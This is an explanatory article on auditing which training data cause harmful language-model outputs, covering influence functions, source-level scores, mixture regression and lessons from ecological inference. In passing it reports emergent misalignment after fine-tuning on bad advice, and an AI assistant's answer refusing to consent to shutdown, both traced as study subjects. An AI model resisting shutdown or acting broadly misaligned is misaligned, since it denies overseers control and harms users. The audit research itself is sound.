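# Choosing the unit of analysis when auditing which training data cause harmful outputs

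## What does a dataset-level influence score measure?

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning research that traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. Much of it now concerns language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece and get nearly all their abilities from their training text. When a language model produces something harmful, its developers can in principle fix the problem by finding the text responsible, removing it and training the model again. An audit of training data is an attempt to find that text.

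Suppose an auditor is investigating why a model recommended a dangerous dose of a drug. Its training corpus combines an encyclopedia, a crawl of web forums, a collection of novels and a batch of dialogues that another model wrote. The auditor must choose a unit of analysis, which is the unit that receives a score. The smallest candidate is the token, the word or fragment of a word that a model handles at one step. Tokens make up documents. A source is all the documents with one origin, such as a website, a collection or a model that generated them, while a genre is all the documents of one kind by topic or form, whatever their source. The largest candidate is the dataset, which developers add or drop as a whole and which may hold one or more sources. A group is any set of training documents that the auditor treats as one unit. The unit of intervention is what the developers then remove, reweight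 or edit, and it can differ from the unit of analysis.

The same document can be grouped by source or by genre. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026), a study of how to choose the proportions of a pretraining corpus, lists web origin, type of content and statistical similarity as common ways of dividing one. Its experiments use a web corpus of 200 billion tokens in which every document has one of 24 topic labels and one of 24 format labels. A forum post about drug doses belongs to a website, a topic and a format, and the website's score need not be similar to the topic's.

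Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large corpus. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to instil a particular behaviour. Both stages reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the text that comes next. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes with respect to each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient.

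Harmful behaviour can come from pretraining data or fine-tuning data. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, tried to identify which of eight pretraining datasets made a small model more likely to produce toxic, biased and untruthful text. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data becomes broadly harmful. After they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, it gave misaligned answers to about 45% of a general set of test questions.

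### The score of a single document

Most dataset-level scores are built from document-level scores, usually starting with the influence function. This tool comes from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into modern machine learning. Deleting a document and retraining the model would show the document's effect directly, but doing this for millions of documents would take too much compute. The influence function instead estimates how the trained parameters would shift if the document counted very slightly more in the training loss, and how that shift would change the behaviour of interest.

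Write θ for the trained parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on document z, and φ(θ) for a measure of the harmful behaviour, for instance the log-probability that the model assigns to the harmful output. In the notation of Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, lightly adapted, the influence of z is

I(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The factor on the right, ∇L(z, θ), is the gradient of the document's own loss. Moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction makes the model predict the document better. If the model already predicts the document well, this gradient is small, and the influence is also small, other things equal. Koh and Liang show for a simple classifier that poorly fitted examples can dominate the influence scores.

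The middle term is the inverse of the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. Multiplying by this inverse shrinks parameter changes that would worsen the model's predictions on the other documents and amplifies those that would barely affect them. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the rest of the data. A document's influence therefore depends on the other training documents, even in this simplest formula. The left-hand term, ∇φ(θ), is the direction in which the harmful behaviour increases. If the whole product is positive, giving the document extra weight moves the model towards the harmful output. Each of the N training documents starts with weight 1/N, so deleting one changes its weight by −1/N, which changes φ by roughly −I(z)/N.

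Papers differ on the sign of influence scores. Koh and Liang's score is positive when giving a training example more weight raises the loss on a test example. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign, so a positive score marks a training example whose removal would make the model less confident. Signs are also easy to misread in an audit, because a lower loss on toxic text means a more toxic model. Below, a positive influence score means that the training data pushes the model towards the harmful output, and a negative score means that it pushes the model away, whatever sign the original work used.

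The choice of φ matters as much as the sign. If an auditor uses the gradient of a harmful answer alone, documents that merely help the model write English or give advice will also score highly. To address this, Paulo and colleagues sample ten answers to each test question, have a second model score how misaligned each one is, and weight each answer by how far its score is above or below the average for that question. The more misaligned and less misaligned answers then have weights of opposite sign, so what all the answers have in common largely cancels.

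No one can compute the formula exactly for a large model, since the Hessian H has a row and a column for every parameter. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues applied to models of up to 52 billion parameters, treats the network's layers as independent. It replaces each layer's block of H with the product of two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the scale along each of the resulting directions. Inverting the smaller matrices takes little compute. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the network with a model that is linear in a compressed version of the network's gradients, then uses a classical formula to estimate how leaving out one example would change that model.

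Gradient similarity drops the Hessian. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which multiplies the gradients of a training example and a test example at several saved points of the training run and adds up the products. A positive product means that a training step on the training example lowers the loss on the test example (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Paulo and colleagues simplify this further by using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients at the end of training.

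Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence function estimates poorly match the results of actually retraining a neural network. The theory assumes that there is a single best setting of the parameters and that training reaches it, and neither is true of large models. In practice, the calculation approximates the effect of slightly adjusting the trained model while keeping it close to its current state. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect it to miss cases in which a document helped reorganise the model during training.

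Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined methods that follow the training run step by step. These methods estimate yet another quantity, the effect of dropping a document from a single update. The researchers also found that the usual formulas assume plain gradient descent even when developers used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step and carries momentum from one step to the next. For a GPT-2 model at one learning rate, correcting this mismatch raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73.

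Such errors can also occur when the unit is a whole dataset. Isonuma and Titov fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on four small datasets, two of which resembled the test task. Retraining without each dataset in turn confirmed that those two had the larger effect. Influence functions ranked both at the top with one approximation to the inverse Hessian, but ranked one of them last with another. By contrast, Paulo and colleagues got similar results whether they filtered data by EK-FAC or gradient similarity. A score's reliability probably depends on the particular estimator, model and dataset, so an auditor has to check it by retraining.

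### From documents to a whole source

A dataset-level influence score is one number for a whole source or dataset, and the same name covers at least four different quantities.

The most common dataset-level influence score is the sum of the scores of the dataset's individual examples. Park and colleagues observe that the vast majority of attribution methods are additive in this way. Dividing the sum by N gives a first-order estimate of how much the harmful behaviour would fall if developers deleted the source without replacing it. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the additivity comes from the approximation, not from retraining itself. Still, *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that summed scores often correlate well with true group effects, even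 when their size is badly off.

An auditor can also divide the sum by the number of documents in the source, which can reverse the ranking. If the forum crawl holds 1,000,000 posts with an average score of 0.001, and the collection of novels holds 1,000 books with an average score of 0.5, the forum's scores sum to 1,000 and the novels' to 500. The forum is then twice as harmful as the novels by the sum, but the novels are 500 times as harmful as the forum by the mean.

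Either ranking can be the right one, depending on what the developers can delete. If they will delete one entire source and care only about the harm, the sum is the relevant figure. If they can delete only 1,000 documents, the mean is, because 1,000 posts picked at random have a total score of about 1 and the 1,000 novels have a total of 500. But counting documents is an odd way to measure how much data is lost when one document is a two-line post and another is a book. If the posts average 100 tokens and the novels 100,000, each source contains 100 million tokens, and the forum is again twice as harmful per token. Baniecki and colleagues avoid the problem by cutting their corpus into sequences of 2,048 tokens, so that every scored item has the same length.

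Sums and means are both hard to estimate in practice. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, and for some searches they first filtered the candidates for overlap in wording with the harmful text. Adding up each source's scores after such a filter would inflate the totals of sources that share vocabulary with that text. A random sample from each source avoids this bias, but the estimate is still noisy because a few sequences score far above the rest, as Grosse and colleagues found when they measured the distribution of influence.

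Retraining yields a score of another kind. Heo and colleagues define the leave-group-out effect of a group g as f(model without g) − f(full model), where f is something that developers want to keep low. With the harm measure φ in place of f, a group that contributes to the harm would receive a negative number, so the convention adopted here requires flipping the sign:

leave-group-out score of g = φ(full model) − φ(model without g)

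Isonuma and Titov measure the loss on toxic text, so the sign of the difference doesn't need to be flipped. A higher loss after a dataset is removed means that the dataset had been making toxic text easier to predict.

"Without g" doesn't specify what, if anything, replaces g in training. In the older version of the experiment, nothing does, so the model trains on less data. Isonuma and Titov object that this overstates the influence of large datasets, because removing one shortens training a great deal. They keep the number of training steps constant by drawing more from the remaining datasets. This separates the effect of the kind of text in a dataset from the effect of its size. It also changes the counterfactual, so that the score compares a dataset with more data from the others instead of showing what the model would have lacked without that dataset.

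Either way, the method needs one retraining for each source on top of the original run, and more if the auditor wants to tell an effect from chance. Paulo and colleagues ran 12 trainings for every filter they tested, combining four starting points with three orderings of the data. Other methods approximate retraining with less computation. Isonuma and Titov update the finished model to raise its loss on one dataset, the reverse of normal training, and then measure what has changed. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses a related form of unlearning to score groups of images. All of these methods require the auditor to know which source each document came from, and *Traceprop* (2026) is one attempt to connect attribution to records of those sources.

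### Regression on the mixture

Mixture regression scores each source without computing the influence of individual documents. Developers train many small proxy models, each on a different blend of the sources, measure each model's behaviour, and fit a formula that predicts the behaviour from the blend. In the linear version, the prediction is β₁π₁ + β₂π₂ + … + β_dπ_d, where π_k is the share of source k in the training budget and β_k is its coefficient. Baniecki and colleagues trained 512 models of 30 million parameters to score 24 topics, and 1,024 models of 60 million parameters to score 288 combinations of topic and format. Fewer runs can be enough, since *Olmix* (2026) recommends at least 3(m + 1) for a log-linear formula over m domains, with m + 1 as the bare minimum. That recommendation comes to 75 runs for 24 domains and 867 for 288.

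Because the shares in every blend add up to one, adding 5 to every coefficient and subtracting 5 from the regression's constant term leaves the prediction for every possible blend unchanged. However many runs there are, they can therefore show a source's effect only relative to the other sources that would take its place. Baniecki and colleagues shift the coefficients so that they average zero, which means each one compares a source with the average source. If an auditor applies the method to harm, some coefficients would be positive even in a corpus of entirely innocuous sources.

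How well a fitted formula predicts new runs also depends on how the blends are chosen. Researchers commonly draw them at random around the corpus's natural proportions. With 288 domains, none of the formulas that Baniecki and colleagues fitted to such blends predicted the ranking of new runs with a correlation above 0.39. On one benchmark, these blends changed the outcome only a fifth as much as blends in which nearly every domain was either absent or at its maximum share, so the regression had little variation to fit. A linear formula fitted to the more extreme blends did as well as the best nonlinear alternative.

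A company's records of old training runs can mislead an auditor who uses them instead of new runs. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, treat the proportions of a mixture like the treatment in a medical trial and the model's behaviour as the outcome, and they warn that developers' logs rarely come from random assignment. If a company reduced its share of forum text in the same month it improved its safety filters, a regression over its past models would attribute some of the filters' effect to the reduction in forum text.

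When Baniecki and colleagues used mixture regression to predict benchmark performance, coefficients from 30-million-parameter models ranked the results of models two and three times larger almost perfectly. Coefficients for harmful behaviour may transfer less well to larger models. Grosse and colleagues traced an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. The most influential sequences for an 810-million-parameter model merely shared short strings of words with the answer, while those for the 52-billion-parameter model included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew. A regression fitted to very small models would have little chance of detecting the second kind of influence.

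### Training on one source alone

The most direct experiment is to train a model on a single source and see what it does. The 45% figure for bad career advice is a score of this kind, provided that "alone" means the source was the only fine-tuning data for a model already pretrained on a vast amount of other text. For pretraining itself, the experiment is feasible only if the source is large enough to supply all the training tokens; otherwise the run has to repeat documents, and repetition has effects of its own. A source-alone result shows that a source can produce the harm without the others, but the harm might remain if developers removed that source.

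Baniecki and colleagues prove that a source-alone result, a mixture coefficient and a mean document score are the same quantity on different scales, assuming that every document has a fixed score and that a run's outcome is the sum of its documents' scores plus noise. Suppose a run uses b documents, and source k makes up a share π_k of them. The run draws bπ_k documents at random from the n_k in that source, so each has a probability of bπ_k/n_k of being included. The expected outcome is then Σ π_k × b × (mean score in source k). Before any centring, the coefficient of a source is therefore b times its mean document score, which is also the expected outcome of a run on that source alone, where π_k = 1.

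### One corpus, several rankings

Even when the effects of documents add up exactly, the scores can differ on which source is worst. In an invented corpus that is 90% encyclopedia, 9% forum posts and 1% model-written dialogues, suppose every document adds a fixed amount to the rate of harmful answers. A full-length training run would produce harmful answers 2% of the time on the encyclopedia alone, 10% on the forum posts alone and 50% on the dialogues alone. A run on the whole corpus would then have a rate of 0.9 × 2 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 50 = 3.2%. The table gives each source's score in percentage points.

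| Score | Encyclopedia | Forum | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source alone | 2.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Sum of document scores, or removal with nothing in its place | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Removal with training length held constant | −10.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Mixture coefficient, centred on the average source | −18.7 | −10.7 | 29.3 |

Each of the three sources ranks first in at least one row. The encyclopedia has the largest sum because it is the largest source, yet replacing it with more of the other two would raise the harmful rate from 3.2% to 14%. The forum's score changes sign because the rows compare it with different baselines. It is worse than the corpus as a whole, so replacing it with more of the other two helps a little, but it is better than the unweighted average of the three sources (20.7%), which is the regression's baseline. The rows differ because they describe different changes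 to the training data, not because of estimation error or interaction between documents.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) treats removing a document, giving it slightly more weight and replacing one mixture with another as distinct counterfactuals, and states that "an estimate for one action does not license another". The influence function is constructed to estimate the effect of a slight change in weight. An auditor who uses it to justify deleting a tenth of the corpus is extrapolating. The extrapolation may well be good, but the score itself is not evidence for it.

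The quantities can differ more in real training runs than they do in the invented corpus. Paulo and colleagues removed a random 20% of the bad career advice, and the rate of misaligned answers barely moved from 45%. When they fine-tuned on only a random 5% of the advice, the rate was slightly higher than with the full set. A random fifth of this dataset therefore has almost no leave-group-out effect, although a random sample a quarter that size is enough to misalign the model when used alone. Reporting only one of these results would be accurate but would mislead a developer deciding what to delete.

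Every score the auditor could pick reduces a source to one number. In the proof by Baniecki and colleagues, a source's documents affect its coefficient only through their mean score. More variation among the documents' scores makes the outcomes of single runs noisier but doesn't change the expected coefficient. A source in which every document is mildly harmful can therefore receive the same score as one in which a handful are extremely harmful.

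## What can group averages reveal about the members of a group?

Ecological inference is the attempt to learn about individuals from data on groups. Political scientists need it because ballots are secret. Election officials publish how each precinct voted and the census describes who lives there, but in most places no public record links a person's race to that person's vote. Epidemiologists have the same problem when agencies release only county averages to protect patients' privacy. An auditor with only one score per source is in a similar position. Researchers have checked the election and health methods against known answers, which gives a fair idea of how much an average can reveal.

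### Illiteracy in 1930

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist Robinson used the 1930 US census to correlate the same variables twice, once across people and once across places. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black (for places, the percentage Black) | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
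| Being foreign-born (for places, the percentage foreign-born) | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The jump in the top row is less alarming than it looks, because a correlation measures how tightly points cluster around a line, and averaging over millions of people removes most of the scatter. The state averages also exaggerate the difference in illiteracy between Black and white people, but by much less than the nearly fivefold rise in the correlation. Robinson's counts put illiteracy at 16.3% among Black people and 2.7% among white people, a difference of about 14 percentage points. In *Bias in Ecological Regression*, Ansolabehere and Rivers (1995) fitted a line to the state percentages, and its slope implied a difference of 25 points, which is still a serious overestimate.

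The bottom row shows a worse failure: 9.9% of immigrants and 3.1% of the native-born were illiterate, but anyone who read the state figures as facts about people would conclude that immigrants were more literate. Ansolabehere and Rivers could not exactly reproduce Robinson's state figures, apparently because he had taken some percentages from the whole population and others from people aged ten or over. With consistent data, the state-level correlation still had the wrong sign.

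Aggregation bias is the difference between a relation measured across groups and the same relation among individuals. Robinson traced it to the fact that an area's percentages come from the row and column totals of a two-by-two table, and many different sets of cell values add up to the same totals. In New England, 76,000 of 6.7 million people were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Those totals would be the same whether all or none of the Black residents were illiterate. According to the census, about 4,000 of them were.

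Robinson also derived a formula in which the correlation across areas is a weighted difference between the correlation among all individuals and the average correlation within areas. The correlations across areas and among individuals can match only if the relation is at least as strong within areas as it is overall, which Robinson thought almost never happened. Robinson advised against using correlations across areas as a substitute for correlations among individuals.

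### What the totals rule out

Totals do still restrict the cells. Take a precinct of N voters in which a share x belongs to category A and the rest to category B. Let b_A be the share of A voters who chose a certain candidate, and b_B the share of B voters who did. The A voters then supplied N·x·b_A votes and the B voters N·(1 − x)·b_B. Adding these and dividing by N gives the candidate's share of the vote, y:

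y = x·b_A + (1 − x)·b_B

Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) call this the accounting identity in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*. It requires no assumptions about voters because it only counts the same votes in two parts. Researchers can observe x and y and want to know b_A and b_B, so each precinct adds one equation and two new unknowns.

In 1953 Duncan and Davis pointed out that b_A and b_B are also shares, so neither can be below 0 or above 1. Their method of bounds computes the range of individual-level values that the group data allow. Suppose that x = 0.6 and y = 0.7 in a precinct of 1,000 voters. There are 600 A voters, 400 B voters and 700 votes for the candidate. Even if all 400 B voters supported the candidate, the other 300 votes must have come from A voters, so b_A is at least 300/600 = 0.5. It could be as high as 1, because 700 votes are enough to cover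 all 600 A voters. The B voters would then have supplied the remaining 100 votes, which makes b_B at least 100/400 = 0.25. The general formulas are

max(0, (y − (1 − x))/x) ≤ b_A ≤ min(1, y/x)

max(0, (y − x)/(1 − x)) ≤ b_B ≤ min(1, y/(1 − x))

In this precinct, b_A lies in [0.5, 1] and b_B lies in [0.25, 1]. The two values are linked, because every vote credited to an A voter is one fewer for the B voters. If b_A is 0.5, then b_B must be 1, and if b_A is 1, then b_B must be 0.25. A voters may therefore have been anywhere from 50 points less likely to 75 points more likely than B voters to support the candidate, so the precinct's returns don't determine which category preferred the candidate.

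When a group is nearly uniform, the bounds are tighter for its majority, but there may be no useful bounds for its minority. If 95% of a precinct's voters are in category A and the candidate again wins 70%, b_A must lie between 0.68 and 0.74, while b_B could be anything from 0 to 1. The bounds are also tight when the outcome is rare. If x is 0.6 again and the candidate wins only 2% of the vote, support can't exceed 3.3% among A voters or 5% among B voters.

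For a whole district or country, researchers average the precinct bounds, weighting each precinct by how many members of the category live there. The resulting bounds are often too wide to be useful. For a 1982 county auditor election in Lee County, South Carolina, Ansolabehere and Rivers calculated that between 17% and 68% of Black voters and between 1% and 51% of white voters had supported the Black candidate. In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2026) used data from 3,115 US counties to compare Covid-19 vaccination rates between Republican voters and everyone else. The Republican rate could have been anywhere from 77.4 points lower to 52.8 points higher.

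In an earlier version of that paper, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) give the bounds for any outcome with a known minimum and maximum, not just for shares. Without those limits, a very high value among A members could always offset a very low one among B members, so the average wouldn't rule out any value for either group.

### Fitting a line across areas

A narrower answer has to come from an assumption about how people behave. The statistician Leo Goodman, also in 1953, considered what would follow if b_A and b_B were the same in every precinct. The accounting identity then becomes the equation of a straight line:

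y = b_B + (b_A − b_B)·x

A researcher can plot each precinct's y against its x, fit a line and extend it to x = 0 and x = 1. The line's height at x = 0 estimates b_B, its height at x = 1 estimates b_A, and its slope estimates b_A − b_B. If the candidate wins 30% of the vote where 20% of voters are in category A, and 60% where 80% are, the line is y = 0.2 + 0.5x. Goodman's regression would then give estimates of 20% support among B voters and 70% among A voters.

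The method allows b values to vary from precinct to precinct, as long as the variation is unrelated to x and, as Kuriwaki and McCartan add, to the precinct's size. If this condition holds, the method can produce two numbers instead of two ranges as wide as [0.5, 1] and [0.25, 1]. Goodman warned against taking the condition for granted.

The regression fails on Robinson's data on immigrants. Ansolabehere and Rivers applied it to the states and got an illiteracy rate of −10.1% for foreign-born white people, when the true rate was 9.9%. For everyone else, the estimate was 6.6% and the true rate 3.5%. They prove that the smaller category always has the larger error. The fitted line has to pass through the overall average, so an error for one category must be balanced by an opposite error for the other, in inverse proportion to their sizes. Immigrants were about 14% of the population, so an error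 of 20 points for them was balanced by an error of only about 3 points for everyone else. A researcher can see that a negative rate is wrong, but would have no such warning if an equally large error gave an estimate between 0 and 100%.

Goodman's assumption fails when there is a contextual effect, meaning that a member's outcome depends on the make-up of the group. Suppose that support among A voters is a + γx and support among B voters is b + γx, so that both rise at the same rate as the A share grows. Substituting these into the accounting identity gives

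y = x(a + γx) + (1 − x)(b + γx) = b + (a − b + γ)x

The x² terms cancel, so the line is still straight. Its slope is now a − b, the difference between A and B voters in the same precinct, plus the contextual effect γ. Researchers observe only the sum, so they can't separate the two. The line y = 0.2 + 0.5x fits all three cases below. The last column assumes two precincts of equal size, with A shares of 20% and 80%.

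| Case | Support among A voters | Support among B voters | A minus B within a precinct | A minus B over all voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contextual effect | 0.7 | 0.2 | +50 points | +50 points |
| Contextual effect alone | 0.2 + 0.5x | 0.2 + 0.5x | 0 | +18 points |
| Contextual effect against the individual difference | 0.7x | 0.2 + 0.7x | −20 points | +5 points |

Data from more precincts would not help, because every new precinct would fall on the same line. The table also shows that "the difference between A and B voters" is ambiguous. In the bottom row, A voters are less supportive than B voters in both precincts but more supportive overall, because most of them live in the precinct where both groups are more supportive. A researcher has to decide which difference matters before choosing a method to estimate it.

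The algebra of a "contextual effect" is the same whether neighbours influence one another, as the term suggests, or people with similar views choose to live in similar places. Kuriwaki and McCartan illustrate the problem with the 1968 presidential campaign of George Wallace, a segregationist. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in counties with larger Black populations, so someone fitting a line to the county results would infer that Black voters favoured him. In a survey of voters across the former Confederacy, only 0.3% of Black respondents reported supporting him. The slope was reversed because white voters supported Wallace more in counties where more Black voters lived. In South Carolina the slope ran the other way, so the same inference would have got the direction right.

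### King's method

The political scientist Gary King published the best-known attempt to do better in a 1997 book, *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*. His method lets each precinct have its own b_A and b_B, and treats these pairs as random draws from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 1. The accounting identity confines each precinct's pair to a line segment, like the one from (0.5, 1) to (1, 0.25) in the worked example. The method finds the distribution that best fits all the segments, then uses it to estimate which part of each segment is most plausible.

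Unlike Goodman's regression, this method gives estimates for individual precincts as well as for the whole district, and its estimates always respect the Duncan–Davis bounds, so they can't be negative. Kuriwaki and McCartan agree that it often improves accuracy when its assumptions hold. They also show that it needs the same central assumption as Goodman's regression, which is that the average b values don't depend on x. The method makes this assumption by drawing every precinct's b values from one distribution, whatever the precinct's x. If the averages do depend on x, the basic method can't correct for it.

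Freedman and colleagues had made much the same complaint early on. They ran the method on data with known answers, found estimates far from the truth, and reported that its diagnostic checks did not distinguish accurate estimates from inaccurate ones. King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that they had raised interesting issues but also misrepresented the work.

Later tests mostly support the critics on the central point. North Carolina publishes each voter's race and party registration, so Kuriwaki and McCartan could run the methods on averages for 2,465 precincts and check the estimates against the voter records. The records showed that 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points. Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more likely to be Democrats than Black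 voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on the line's height at x = 1.

The error can also go the other way. Kuriwaki and McCartan used anonymous ballot records from 63 congressional districts to count the people who voted for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's House candidate. Most of the methods, including King's, tended to underestimate this number. Biden and Trump voters were least likely to split their vote in their own candidate's strongest precincts. King's method had smaller errors here than a popular family of rival models. But a researcher who knows only that the assumption has failed can't tell from the averages whether the estimate is too high or too low.

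### Putting limits on the contextual effect

Two decades after the book, King and three co-authors dropped the assumption that had caused the trouble. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, allow support in each category to rise or fall with x in a straight line, at rates that may differ. In the notation used above, it is a + γ_A·x among A voters and b + γ_B·x among B voters, on average. The accounting identity then gives a curve:

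y = b + (a − b + γ_B)x + (γ_A − γ_B)x²

Fitting the curve produces three coefficients, but the model has four unknowns. The intercept gives b. The curvature gives the difference between the two contextual effects, but not the size of either one. So a straight scatterplot is evidence only that the two effects are about equal, not that they are absent.

Jiang and colleagues therefore look for the range of possible values of the missing quantity instead of a single estimate. For the line y = 0.2 + 0.5x, where the contextual effects are equal, support among A voters is (0.7 − γ) + γx. If the model holds from x = 0 to x = 1, γ can't exceed 0.7, because support among A voters would be negative at x = 0. Support among B voters at x = 1 is 0.2 + γ, so γ can't be below −0.2. The difference between A and B voters in the same precinct, 0.5 − γ, must then lie between −20 and +70 points, so its sign is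 still unknown.

The gain can be much larger. In one example, the candidate wins 10% of the vote in every precinct, and group A's share of voters is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across precincts. The Duncan–Davis bounds put overall support among A voters between 1% and 19%. Assuming linear contextual effects narrows that range to between 6.7% and 13.3%.

The assumption could be wrong, so Jiang and colleagues use the new range only when the data pass a check that doesn't require knowing the truth. In the 2018 version, for instance, the new range had to overlap the Duncan–Davis bounds. For the published version, Jiang, King and colleagues (2019) assembled 8,430 datasets with known answers, while earlier work had relied on about a dozen. In the 88% of datasets that passed the published version's check, the new ranges were on average 44% narrower than the Duncan–Davis bounds and contained the truth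 about 99% of the time. For the other 12%, the method uses the Duncan–Davis bounds. This is a far stronger record than any single-number method has, though the new ranges are still, on average, more than half as wide as the Duncan–Davis bounds.

### Assuming only a direction

A researcher may have good reason to think a contextual effect is positive without knowing how large it is. Elzayn and colleagues show how much can be inferred from the sign by combining Goodman's regression with the neighbourhood model, which Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1991. This model assumes that A and B members of the same area behave alike, as in the middle row of the table above. Any overall difference between the categories then comes from where their members live.

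The neighbourhood model's estimate always equals Goodman's slope multiplied by the share of the variation in membership that lies between areas. That share is 0.36 for the two precincts in the table, so the model's estimate is 0.36 × 50, or 18 points.

The methods also err in predictable directions. Goodman's slope includes the contextual effect, so it overstates the overall difference when that effect is positive. The neighbourhood model ignores differences between the groups within areas, so it understates the overall difference when A members have the higher rate within areas. If the contextual effect and the within-area difference have the same sign, both estimates share that sign and the true difference lies between them, here between 18 and 50 points. A researcher therefore only has to assume that the signs match, a condition that Elzayn and colleagues call contextual reinforcement,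 and the slope then shows whether they are positive or negative. The bottom row of the table breaks this condition, and its true difference of 5 points falls outside the range.

For vaccination, the neighbourhood model gave a rate 5.5 points lower among Republican voters, and Goodman's regression gave a rate 47.9 points lower. The first figure is about 11% of the second because only about 11% of the variation in party support lay between counties. If contextual reinforcement holds, the true gap was between −47.9 and −5.5 points. That range is 67% narrower than the original bounds and excludes zero, which they did not. Assuming only that Republicans had lower rates than their neighbours in the same county would have narrowed the bounds by 45%, and assuming only a negative contextual effect would have narrowed them by 22%.

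Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect reinforcement. If Republicans were more reluctant to be vaccinated, counties with many Republicans would probably elect leaders less keen on vaccine mandates, and local norms might discourage Democrats too. To check, they matched voter registrations to health records for about 1.3 million people and found that both associations were negative. The sample didn't have to be representative enough to measure the national gap, because they needed only the signs of the two associations. Without this check, the narrower range would rest on a plausible but untested account of county politics.

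### Comparing areas that are alike

Another approach is to keep the single estimate and try to make Goodman's assumption more believable. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (McCartan and Kuriwaki, 2025) discusses research on exposure to air pollution by race and income, for which only averages by ZIP code were available. Goodman's assumption would imply that a low-income resident of Los Angeles breathes air as polluted, on average, as a low-income resident of rural Montana. That is absurd, but low-income residents of ZIP codes with the same population density, climate and industry might breathe roughly equally polluted air, on average.

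McCartan and Kuriwaki therefore require only that, among areas with the same measured characteristics, the average b values are unrelated to x and to the area's population. They prove that this is enough to recover the true average for each category, as long as x still varies among those areas. In the simplest version of the method, the researcher fits a regression in which the effect of x can change with the area's characteristics, then uses it to predict what each area's outcome would be if everyone there belonged to category A. The estimate for category A is the average of these predictions, weighted by the number of A members in each area.

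The proviso about x can be hard to meet because the characteristics that best justify the assumption may also predict x closely. In the Wallace example, Kuriwaki and McCartan consider controlling for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. White voters in counties with similar 1860 shares might well have supported Wallace at similar rates whatever the current Black share. But the 1860 share predicts the current Black share so closely that controlling for it would leave little variation in x, and the estimate would be very unstable.

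In the North Carolina test, Kuriwaki and McCartan controlled for education, income, age, population density and distance to a city or university, which removed 6 points of the 18-point error in the estimated gap between Black and white voters. Since no one can test the assumption from averages alone, they also derived a limit on how far an unmeasured characteristic could shift an estimate, given how strongly it is related to x and to the outcome. The measured characteristics help show how strong those relationships could realistically be. For the Wallace vote, the estimate had the wrong sign even with controls, and leaving out the state alone could have shifted it by nearly 100 percentage points. In the registration data, leaving out any one characteristic would have added less than 10 points of bias. Kuriwaki and McCartan concluded that the racial gap in registration was real, although their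 estimate of its size was still about 10 points too high.

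## What do scores for training sources imply about their documents?

An auditor with one score per source can use the same arithmetic as a political scientist with one result per precinct. Sources correspond to precincts, and documents to voters. Suppose a classifier flags some of the documents, perhaps for containing insults or amateur medical advice. The flagged share of a source's documents corresponds to x, the share of voters in category A, and the source's mean influence score corresponds to y, the candidate's share of the vote. The auditor wants to know the mean score of the flagged documents, because developers could easily delete those and keep the rest.

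### When an auditor has only source scores

An auditor needs this arithmetic only if they cannot score every document reliably. Scoring a document requires its gradient, and computing gradients for a whole corpus takes about as much computation as training on it once. The scores may also be unreliable. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), a study of attribution while a model acquires an ability, found that rankings from one training run did not transfer to other runs, although patterns across families of training data replicated. Other audits rely on retraining, which produces one result for each source that the developers leave out.

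Outsiders have much less information. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must name all large public datasets and the top 10% of the web domains the company scraped. Small and medium-sized companies need to name only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that companies may describe some private datasets only "in a general manner". A complete summary would therefore identify many sources but not list their documents or give any influence scores.

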